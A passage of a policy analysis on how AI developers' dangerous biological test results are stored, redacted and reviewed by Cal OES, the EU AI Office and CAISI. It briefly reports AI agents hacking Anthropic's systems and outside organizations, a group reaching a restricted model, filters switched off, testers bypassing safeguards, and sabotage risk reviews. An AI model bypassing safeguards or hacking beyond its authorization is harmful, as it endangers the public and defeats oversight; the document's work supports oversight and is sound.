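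The federal government can claim the state secrets privilege over information whose disclosure would endanger national security, and this can keep evidence out of a case even between private parties. An agency usually has only weaker privileges for an unclassified report, and a judge can weigh those against the litigant's need. SB 53 does not mention subpoenas or discovery. Classification therefore protects the government's own evidence better, but it can also deprive victims of proof.

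Sealing a transcript may not keep it safe. Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) reports that hackers had access to sealed files in the US federal courts for several years and specifically searched for them. They used stolen passwords and a flaw in an outdated server. The courts began introducing multifactor authentication, a basic precaution, only in May 2025. By late September, more than 20 federal courts had stopped electronic access to sealed documents, according to Bloomberg's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). A judge in a biological case could instead keep the transcripts out of the court's filing system and require experts to read them at a secure site.

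Congress can ask for either kind of document, and FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from it. Members can read classified material without a clearance, but their staff need one, so a committee's biology adviser who lacks one might be unable to help members understand a classified transcript. Members can act faster and in public when the material is unclassified. Senator Chuck Grassley sent CISA a letter about the ChatGPT uploads nine days after the press reported them (Grassley (2026)).

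Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General and Cal OES may send incident reports to the legislature. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to public safety and national security, but the law has no rules for how lawmakers must store the reports.

### The developer's own copy

Several security failures at AI companies in 2026 suggest how an attacker might reach a biological finding before any official sees it. None is known to have exposed biological results.

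One breach began at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was breached through LiteLLM, widely used open-source software that hackers had tampered with (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. AI developers investigated whether the breach had revealed their training methods (The Next Web, 2026).

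Information from that breach then helped outsiders reach a restricted model. In April 2026 a small group on Discord got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location partly from information stolen from Mercor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

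In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations. It also said that it had noticed some of the activity itself and cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the security implications. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software.

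At Anthropic, then, the office software and the contractors were easier to reach than the most valuable files. A biological finding could be in either place, since the company might lock its transcripts in a restricted archive while its scientists describe the worst results in chat messages and meetings. Spoken discussions are vulnerable too. Tangermann mentions the October arrest of a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI.

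The developer's copy is probably the weakest point for a privately funded finding, because more people use it, contractors may have access, and it exists under every arrangement. The 2026 cases support this but don't prove it, since nobody has published a comparable test of an agency's storage. California law does little to protect the developer's copy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but not how they secure test results. A developer that redacts a public report must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so it can't destroy the dangerous parts.

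### Whether the details should leave the company

Giving a government agency a copy of the developer's transcripts adds to the existing risk of theft, but the increase can be small if the agency stores its copy well. As an invented example, suppose that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the developer's copy and a 2% chance of stealing the agency's, and that the two risks are independent. The yearly chance of at least one theft rises from 5% to 6.9%. If the agency keeps its copy offline and cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the total is about 5.1%.

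A stolen transcript from a test with the filters off can also be more useful to an attacker than the released model, which may refuse to give the same advice. The objection to careless copying is therefore sound, but it does not justify keeping officials away from the evidence, because they can read the most hazardous transcripts on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. The company would have to preserve the originals in a form it could not alter between visits.

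Classification would reduce some of the risk from an official copy, but it can leave a danger in place for longer. If government testers found a filter bypass and classified it, they could not show it to company engineers without clearances. Anyone else who discovered the flaw could use it until officials declassified the details or found a cleared engineer to fix it. An unclassified report could go to the company's engineers the same day.

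### Which layers need more than a confidential report

| Layer | Is a confidential report enough? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Yes | Little, since developers usually publish it |
| Scores and methods | Yes | A clear exemption from records requests, and encrypted storage |
| Transcripts | Only with stricter handling | Named readers, and either an offline computer or reading at the company |
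| Safeguard failures | Yes after the repair, and before it only with stricter handling | Fast access for the engineers who can fix the flaw |

Classification still makes sense when officials combine the company's report with intelligence, because the resulting analysis could reveal their sources. It also makes sense when a government commissions a test that is likely to produce unusually dangerous results.

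Nobody has published the facts needed to choose between keeping transcripts on an offline computer and fully classifying them. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could compare how often outsiders and insiders have taken files from classified and unclassified systems of similar size and value. Security testers could plant a harmless file that looks like a biological transcript at a developer and at an agency, then see which copy they reach first.

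Researchers could also measure how much a stolen transcript would help a novice. They would give one group of novices the released model with its filters on, give another group the same model plus transcripts made with the filters off, and set both groups a harmless laboratory task. If the transcripts helped little, an encrypted government system would probably be safe enough. If they greatly improved the novices' success, the case for storing both the government's and the developer's copies at a classified level would be much stronger.

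## Public reports with the dangerous parts removed

A developer can publish most of a biological result and keep only the dangerous details confidential. It writes a public report with those details removed and a complete version that officials hold or can request. The EU's code of practice works this way for companies that sign it. In California the complete version normally stays with the company, so nobody outside it, including officials, can compare the two and tell whether a passage was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

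### What the rules let companies remove

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the public version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

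Both conditions are easy to avoid, because they apply only to redactions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but doesn't define how detailed a summary must be. A company that blacks out the size of each group in a trial has to explain why, but it can avoid this by never including the group sizes in the summary.

The five-year rule preserves the evidence but does not require sharing it with anyone, though the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit over a misleading report.

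In the EU, the AI Office already has the complete Model Report, so the Code's rules on removals apply only to the published summary. The text by Samwald and colleagues requires that summary to give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies may remove whatever would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They must also keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request.

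The Code requires much less public disclosure. Signatories have to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can skip publication for a model that is no riskier than a comparable one already assessed. They do not have to mark or justify what they remove. European readers may therefore know less about the removals than Californian readers, but the AI Office can compare the full and public versions and ask about any differences.

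### What companies publish now

Anthropic publishes a system card for each model. Under its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it also publishes a redacted risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. The July 2026 version of the policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redaction, but allows others. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief, though often very general, reason for it.

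Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first report under the current policy, came out in February. It rates the risk that Anthropic's models help individuals or small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of weapon as low but with substantial uncertainty. It also includes a section on universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. One entire appendix is missing, and the contents page lists it as "[Appendix redacted]" without giving its subject or a reason for the redaction.

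The August report disclosed a serious safeguard failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block biological weapons advice did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and some 133 million exchanges took place. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

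Anthropic published this after closing the gap, so attackers could no longer exploit it. The company also revised its February rating from very low to low. In February, Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk, so there was nothing about the problem to redact. An outsider who compared the public and complete versions of the February report would probably have found nothing missing, so checking the redactions, even perfectly, cannot replace checking the assessment itself.

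The August report did withhold one incident completely, which concerned the behavior of a model rather than biology. Anthropic had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal documents, and published the model's criticism that the report could have included an abstracted account of the incident. Claude Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, but its criticism is reasonable, since readers usually learn more from an abstracted account than from none.

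Outside testers can also publish results themselves. SecureBio did so for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that the model also performed strongly on tasks it carried out as an agent, although those results were less conclusive than its scores on fixed questions. When testers publish, readers get a second account of what a model can do, but they still don't learn from it what the developer left out of its own report.

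Anthropic makes a similar division for misuse by real customers. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes selected cases that the company disrupted, including biological ones, and the company shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate.

Outsiders can find weaknesses in an assessment with limited information and without seeing hazardous transcripts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5.1 cannot substitute for expert researchers on chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers said that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for this ability in May 2026, and they called for new tests and independent risk assessments.

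Other criticisms are harder to make from the public version. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that companies rarely explain why strong biological scores are compatible with safety, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests underestimate a model. A later essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes a change in how developers argue for safety. They used to argue that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have since said that their most powerful models might have such abilities and that safeguards prevent misuse. The best evidence for this newer claim is how well the filters withstand attack. This is also what attackers most want to know, so redaction now tends to remove the evidence on which a company's case for safety depends.

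### What a good public report should contain

The rules on redaction govern what a company may take out, but hardly what it must leave in. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, fills this gap for benchmarks. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a realistic threat
- how the questions and the grading work
- how testers drew out the model's abilities
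- how the model scored
- how people scored on the same test
- how the developer interpreted the results

For each benchmark, a report earns one point for every criterion it meets and half a point for every one it partly meets. Only information in the report itself counts. The standard measures how well a company describes its tests, not how good they are, so a report on a poor test can score well if it discloses the test's flaws.

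A company loses no points for leaving out hazardous details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact a sample question, which they invented for the purpose. They black out the dangerous agent and the steps of the answer. They leave in the structure of the task, the laboratory it assumes, its difficulty compared with the other questions, and the approximate length of the removed passages, so a reader can judge how demanding the test is without learning the procedure.

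*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), by three of the standard's designers, checks how far developers' reports meet it. The paper examines spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven by none. Even on its best-documented test, the Claude report met only 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini report 5 of 19, counting partial credit.

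Safety does not explain many of these gaps. The Gemini report omitted the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, the same score of 59% on a virology test in which a model picks one answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which a model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Publishing the experts' scores or using the harder format would not have helped anyone make a weapon.

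None of the reports gave a sample question or full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have withheld these details for fear of helping attackers, but point out that a company could redact a sample question or have a third party vouch for the testing methods.

STREAM's biggest limitation is that it covers only benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. STREAM does not yet cover expert sessions and uplift studies, which need a reporting standard more than benchmarks do because they produce some of the most hazardous records.

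### The invented finding in two versions

The fictional developer's result comes from an uplift study and expert sessions, so STREAM does not strictly apply to it. Most of the standard's questions are still relevant, and the company could divide the result as follows.

| Layer | Stays in the public report | Appears in general terms | Moves to the confidential version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | The model gives novices meaningful help with a step relevant to weapons, and needs added safeguards | Nothing | Nothing |
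| Scores and methods | 20 of 50 people succeeded with the model and 10 of 50 without it, the confidence interval, the time limit, the model version, and whether the filters were on | The task, described as a harmless laboratory procedure | The exact task, the weapons step it resembles, and the parts where the model helped most |
| Transcripts | The number of expert sessions, and how many produced usable advice | The experts' reasons for calling the advice usable | The experts' sessions, and any participants' chats that identify the task |
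| Safeguard failures | The fact that testers got past the filters, and the date of the repair | The repaired bypass, described by type | The wording of both bypasses, and the plan for repairing the one that still works |

The confidence interval should stay because it is harmless, and without it the doubling would look far more certain than it is.

It is harder to decide whether a public report should identify the parts of the task where the model helped most. A biosecurity official would want to know whether the model mainly finds facts or fixes failed experiments, since that shows which barrier to an attack is weakening. An attacker could use the same information to decide what to ask the model. The developer should therefore give the information to officials, and publish a general description only if an outside biologist agrees that it is safe.

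If the public report mentions a working bypass of the model's filters, attackers will know that one exists, but if it praises the filters and omits the bypass, readers get a false picture. The best solution is to repair the filters before releasing the model. If the company releases the model anyway, it can report that testers found ways past the filters and that it has not yet blocked all of them, without describing any that still work.

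The public report also needs a note explaining each removal. For the experts' sessions, the company could write that it removed transcripts containing usable advice on a dangerous procedure. It could also name an independent institute that has read the transcripts and agrees that they support the published conclusion.

### Whether a removal protects the public or the company

Suppose the fictional developer's filters fail on a simple request that every rival's filters block. Leaving a description of the failure out of the public report protects the public until the developer fixes the flaw, but it also protects the developer's reputation. Readers of the public report cannot tell which reason was decisive.

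An independent reviewer who reads both versions can judge whether the redactions are justified, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already done this for other risks. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage, the danger that a model undermines its own developer's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February risk report, drew on a version with five passages withheld from the public. For the Claude Mythos Preview risk report, Anthropic said it would ask internal reviewers and some external ones whether its redactions were appropriate. These reviews show that a company can let outsiders judge its redactions without publishing the redacted material.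 But they concern sabotage and automated research, and a biological review would need people who can recognize a dangerous protocol.

Anthropic's policy has a sensible list of questions for a reviewer of its redactions: how much the company removed, whether its public reasons are sound, whether the redactions fairly balance its interests against the public's, and whether any removed passage bears on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the company. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

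The policy's weakness is that Anthropic must commission a review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A heavily redacted report on a model that is very dangerous in biology would not require a review if the model fell below that threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases, but according to The Next Web it did not do so for the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised that report's openness on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which an outside review could have tested.

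Readers of other companies' reports also have to rely on trust. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that even detailed risk reports rely largely on what a company chooses to report about itself.

Legislators could make abuse harder without waiting for a system of reviewers. They could list facts that a company may never remove for safety reasons, such as the number of participants, the uncertainty of the result and whether the filters were on. They could also require companies to label each removal as made for safety or commercial reasons, and to publish details of a failed safeguard once it is repaired and the method used to bypass it no longer works on other models.

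The AI Office is well placed to find out how common the abuse is, because it can compare many companies' complete reports with their public summaries. It could ask biologists to classify a sample of the omitted passages as hazardous, commercially sensitive or neither, and publish the totals. If many of the passages in the last group would have changed a reader's view of the risk, the case for compulsory outside review would be strong.

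### What a redacted report can still give away

Readers can sometimes work out what a company removed. Suppose a benchmark has four topics with equal numbers of questions. The company publishes an overall score of 60% and scores of 50%, 55% and 60% for three topics, but withholds the fourth because it is the most sensitive. The four scores must average 60%, so the missing one is 75%. The redaction fails to hide the score and draws attention to the topic where the model is strongest. Statistical agencies face the same problem with tables about small groups of people, and often withhold a second figure so that nobody can calculate the first.

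Explaining a redaction can also help attackers. If a company writes that it "removed a description of how the filters fail in long conversations" rather than just "removed for public safety," attackers learn where to start. SB 53 allows for this by requiring companies to describe what they removed only as far as safety permits. The company then decides how vague to be, and a vague label also makes it easier to hide something embarrassing.

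A series of reports can reveal more than any single report. If a company warns of an unrepaired weakness in February and repeats the warning in August, attackers learn that the weakness has lasted six months. Before publication, a reviewer should therefore read each new report alongside the earlier ones and try to reconstruct the missing parts.

Developers could measure how much a redacted report helps an attacker by running an uplift study on the report. They would set up a model with filters that block a harmless topic, write a public report on those filters in the usual way, and ask two groups of testers to get past the filters. Only one group would read the report. If that group succeeded no more often than the other, companies could safely publish fuller explanations of what they remove. If it succeeded much more often, companies should move more of the description of their safeguards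 to the confidential version.

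## Can the agencies that receive the reports judge them and act?

A report improves safety only if the officials who receive it can understand it and make the company act on it. None of the three main agencies is strong in both respects. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to require changes and a growing technical staff, but it depends on contractors for much of its biological testing. CAISI can test models and consult the federal government's weapons scientists, but it can't order a developer to do anything. California's Cal OES has good contacts with police and intelligence agencies, but it doesn't test models and has no power to order changes.

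### Cal OES

The Governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to run SB 53's reporting system, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES would have 1,914 positions in all, most of them for disaster response, grants and emergency communications.

Two people can handle the volume. If ten large developers each sent a summary every quarter, there would be 40 a year to read. It is less clear whether the two could challenge what a summary says. The proposal says the money would pay for the channels through which companies and the public submit reports, and does not mention evaluating them. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, would get eight positions and $2.2 million. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the department's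 eight positions were expected to be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries.

Cal OES could borrow a virologist from the state health department or a university. But SB 53 allows only people with a specific need to know to see reports on internal use, so the agency's lawyers would first have to agree that an outside scientist qualifies.

Cal OES's access to threat intelligence is much better. It houses the State Threat Assessment Center, and its acting director, Tina Curry, told senators in March that the center was in "real time connection" with federal partners and the intelligence community, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026). Those contacts would help if a customer were using a model to plan an attack, but they would not help an official decide whether a trial with 50 people in each group was large enough.

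Even an official who fully understood a report could do little with it. SB 53 does not let Cal OES test a model or order a company to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already in use. The Attorney General can sue over a violation of SB 53 or seek an injunction under other laws, but either could take months.

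The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step and defends its basic design. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify what they say. The report lists several early choices that will shape California's approach for years, including how officials sort incident reports by urgency. However, the state has barely begun to verify what companies disclose about biological risks.

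Cal OES has at least started to hire from the field. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. But another co-writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing for such people with the companies it oversees.

### The AI Office

The AI Office has far more people. Before its enforcement powers took effect, it employed more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a later count of 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined, with about 40 more positions expected in 2027.

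That would bring the two units to about 110 staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser.

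The office buys in biological expertise. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it belongs to a consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, that won a three-year contract to help the office monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio has four tasks:

- fit existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's system
- write new tests for threats that existing ones miss
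- check the tests' quality and measure how well human experts do on them
- build the software to run them consistently on each new model

The contract should let officials put the same questions to every developer's model and compare the scores with those of the same experts, which no company's own report allows. But it also relies heavily on one small organization, SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models before release and has an earlier contract to write biological tests for CAISI. If SecureBio's tests miss a kind of danger, a developer and two governments could all miss it. The tests SecureBio describes seem to measure what a model knows and can plan, so the AI Office would still rely on others for laboratory trials.

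### What the AI Office can compel

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice. In these, the office's staff question a developer about how it assesses and reduces risks. The dialogues began before the office could punish developers, and they continue now that it can.

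If talks with the company fail, officials can demand documents, then evaluate the model themselves, then require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph describes another route that may often be quicker, in which the company offers commitments to address a risk and the Commission makes them binding.

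Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require measures against a systemic risk, including a biological one, only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so an alarming Model Report is not enough by itself. The Act also lets companies release models without prior approval. The Commission can recall a model after release if the company hosts it and can switch it off, but a recall would achieve little if thousands of people have already downloaded the model's files.

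The office used its formal powers within weeks of getting them. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first requests for information, sent in August, asked how companies protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some developers received no request because officials were already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

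In September, after AI agents under test had hacked into outside organizations, a European Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. More questions followed in November, and the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel of independent experts contributed some of them.

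By early December the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall. The known questions about incidents concern loss of control, not biology. On November 23 the panel did discuss the scope of its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so this work has only begun.

Critics want the office to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarizes an open letter in which three advocacy groups and their supporters object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but the letter's objection doesn't depend on speed. Officials who can only read a developer's account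 of its tests can catch contradictions in it but can't discover what the tests missed.

The extent of the powers is also disputed. Lawyers told Constantin's outlet that the Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing outside those powers. If they are right, the office might struggle to investigate a biological danger in a model that a company has tested but not yet sold. The dispute matters less for a model already on sale, because its developer owes the assessment anyway.

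### Why biological reports are hard to compare

An official who understands one report may still be unable to rank it against another. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, attributes this to the wide discretion that current rules give developers and describes three resulting problems.

Developers use different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their reports hard to compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model raised novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, and another reports a rise from 50% to 75%. The first model looks more dangerous by relative increase, because it doubled the success rate while the second multiplied it by 1.5, but the second added more percentage points (25 rather than 20). If the companies tested different tasks, neither measure shows which model is more dangerous.

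Developers have also concentrated on the version of a model they sell to the general public. They pay less consistent attention to trusted access programs, in which vetted users such as biologists may get a model with fewer restrictions. A filter that works well for ordinary customers is no protection if an attacker gets into such a program. Regulators can also see little of who inside a company learns of a worrying result, how quickly they learn of it, and what they do.

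GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Developers should:

- test the biological risks of trusted access programs
- set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release
- report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse
- tie each capability threshold to a named response
- report uplift in a standard format

The fourth would help an agency act. If a company has written that it will restrict access when novice success doubles, an official only has to check whether it did so, and doesn't have to argue from scratch about the right response. The third is harder to carry out. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

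Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code of Practice. GovAI belongs to the consortium that advises the office, so it is well placed to understand the problem but also has a stake in the office's expansion.

### CAISI

CAISI has been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for its parent agency's work on AI, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts the center's funding for the year at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed in January that the center "can certainly benefit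 from more resources."

Pay also limits whom it can hire. Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

Like the AI Office, CAISI gets some of its tests from outside. Besides the SecureBio contract, it has a partnership with Scale AI, which published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks, in October (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops models that such a benchmark could test, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may still be sound, but CAISI needs enough chemists and biologists of its own to check it.

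The center's great advantage is that its agreements let its staff test unreleased models themselves. As a federal body, it can also give cleared staff access to intelligence.

What happens to CAISI's findings is less certain. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

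A direct line to the White House could help, since a warning that reaches the President's staff is more likely to produce action than one that stays in the Commerce Department. But those staff also want American companies to win the AI race. If they played down a biological finding, nobody outside would know, because the center no longer publishes. No statute protects the center. A House committee approved a bill in June that would establish it in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress has not enacted the bill.

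| | Cal OES | AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | Two positions and $618,000 proposed for SB 53 | 71 people in the two main units, with about 40 more positions expected in 2027 | A small staff and about $15 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Biological expertise | None in the budget request | Mostly from a contracted consortium | Partly from contractors, with federal laboratories to consult |
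| Own tests of models | No right to test | Can demand access | By agreement with developers |
| Threat intelligence | Through its threat assessment center | Depends on member states | Available to cleared staff |
| Power to require a change | None, though the Attorney General can sue | Up to recall and fines | None |

### Would a classified agency do better?

The people who know most about biological weapons mostly work elsewhere. The US national laboratories and the Department of Homeland Security's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, study how dangerous agents behave, and intelligence services study the groups that might want them. These scientists and analysts know which steps have defeated real weapon-makers, while the designers of a public benchmark have to work that out from open sources. They might say at once whether the step that novices learned in the invented finding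 is a real obstacle or one that most attackers get past anyway.

That expertise is not enough to judge the reports and act on them. A weapons scientist can recognize a dangerous protocol and still miss that the company tested the model with its filters on. The agencies also specialize, and the nuclear weapons laboratories are best known for their work on nuclear weapons, although they have biologists too. A security clearance also doesn't give anyone authority over a private company. If a laboratory judged the model too dangerous to release, it would have to persuade someone with legal power, just as CAISI would.

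A joint arrangement gets most of the benefit. A few biologists at a civilian agency would hold clearances and read the company's unclassified report at their own desks. They would then meet intelligence analysts in a secure room to ask whether the finding matches anything known about an attacker. Afterward, they would give their colleagues an instruction they can follow, such as "treat this as urgent." In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force along these lines with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

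Adding cleared biologists to a civilian agency has drawbacks. Clearances take months, so one or two people can become a bottleneck. Cleared staff also can't tell a company the secret reasons for delaying a release, and the company may refuse or go to court. This would be harder still in the EU, which relies on its member states for most intelligence, because a government may not want to share it with Brussels. The arrangement is still better than moving all the reports to a classified agency, since most of the work, such as checking group sizes, filter settings and repairs, doesn't require secret information.

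### The invented finding, from inbox to decision

Suppose all three agencies learn of the fictional developer's model in the same week.

Suppose Cal OES receives a quarterly summary in which a company reports that its model gave novices meaningful help. An official with no training in biology or statistics may see nothing to ask about, and the review could end there. If she does ask for the group sizes and transcripts, the company can decline. If it agrees, she still needs permission to show them to a virologist. If the virologist is alarmed, Cal OES can urge the company to fix its filters or can refer the matter to the Attorney General. But the Attorney General has no case under SB 53 if the company told the truth and followed its own framework.

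An official at the AI Office can see from the Model Report within an hour how uncertain the doubling is. The delay is more likely to come before anyone reads it, since the report may arrive on the day of release while the safety unit is busy with hacking incidents. Once someone reads it, the office can ask for more transcripts and run the consortium's tests. If the company resists, officials must consult the member states' representatives, arrange access to the model and finish an evaluation before they can order a repair. That could take months, and the model would stay on sale throughout. A company that wants to avoid this may fix the bypass during the first conversation.

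CAISI may never see the novice trial, but its testers have the model before release. They might find the same hazardous advice in a few days and ask a national laboratory how serious it is, so CAISI could understand the problem faster and in more depth than regulators in Brussels. But it can only tell the company and the White House and hope that one of them acts. If the company disagrees and releases the model, CAISI has no power to order it to stop and, at present, no published report that could embarrass it.

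### How to tell whether an agency is competent

Staff numbers are a poor guide to whether an agency can judge these reports, since 40 cybersecurity specialists may miss what one virologist would see. A direct test would be better. Independent scientists could write 20 fictional biological reports and plant a serious flaw in ten of them, such as a trial too small to detect anything, a test run with the model's filters on, or a conclusion that the transcripts contradict. Agency staff would review all 20 without knowing which were flawed. An agency that caught nine of the ten flaws and wrongly objected to one sound report would be doing well. The score should count false alarms, because an agency that objected to all 20 reports would also catch every flaw.

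A second exercise could test whether the agency can act. An auditor would give officials a fictional finding with a working filter bypass and time how long they took to reach a biologist, question the company, get the bypass fixed and confirm that the fix worked. If the exercise stopped because nobody had the authority to take the next step, legislators would know which power to add.

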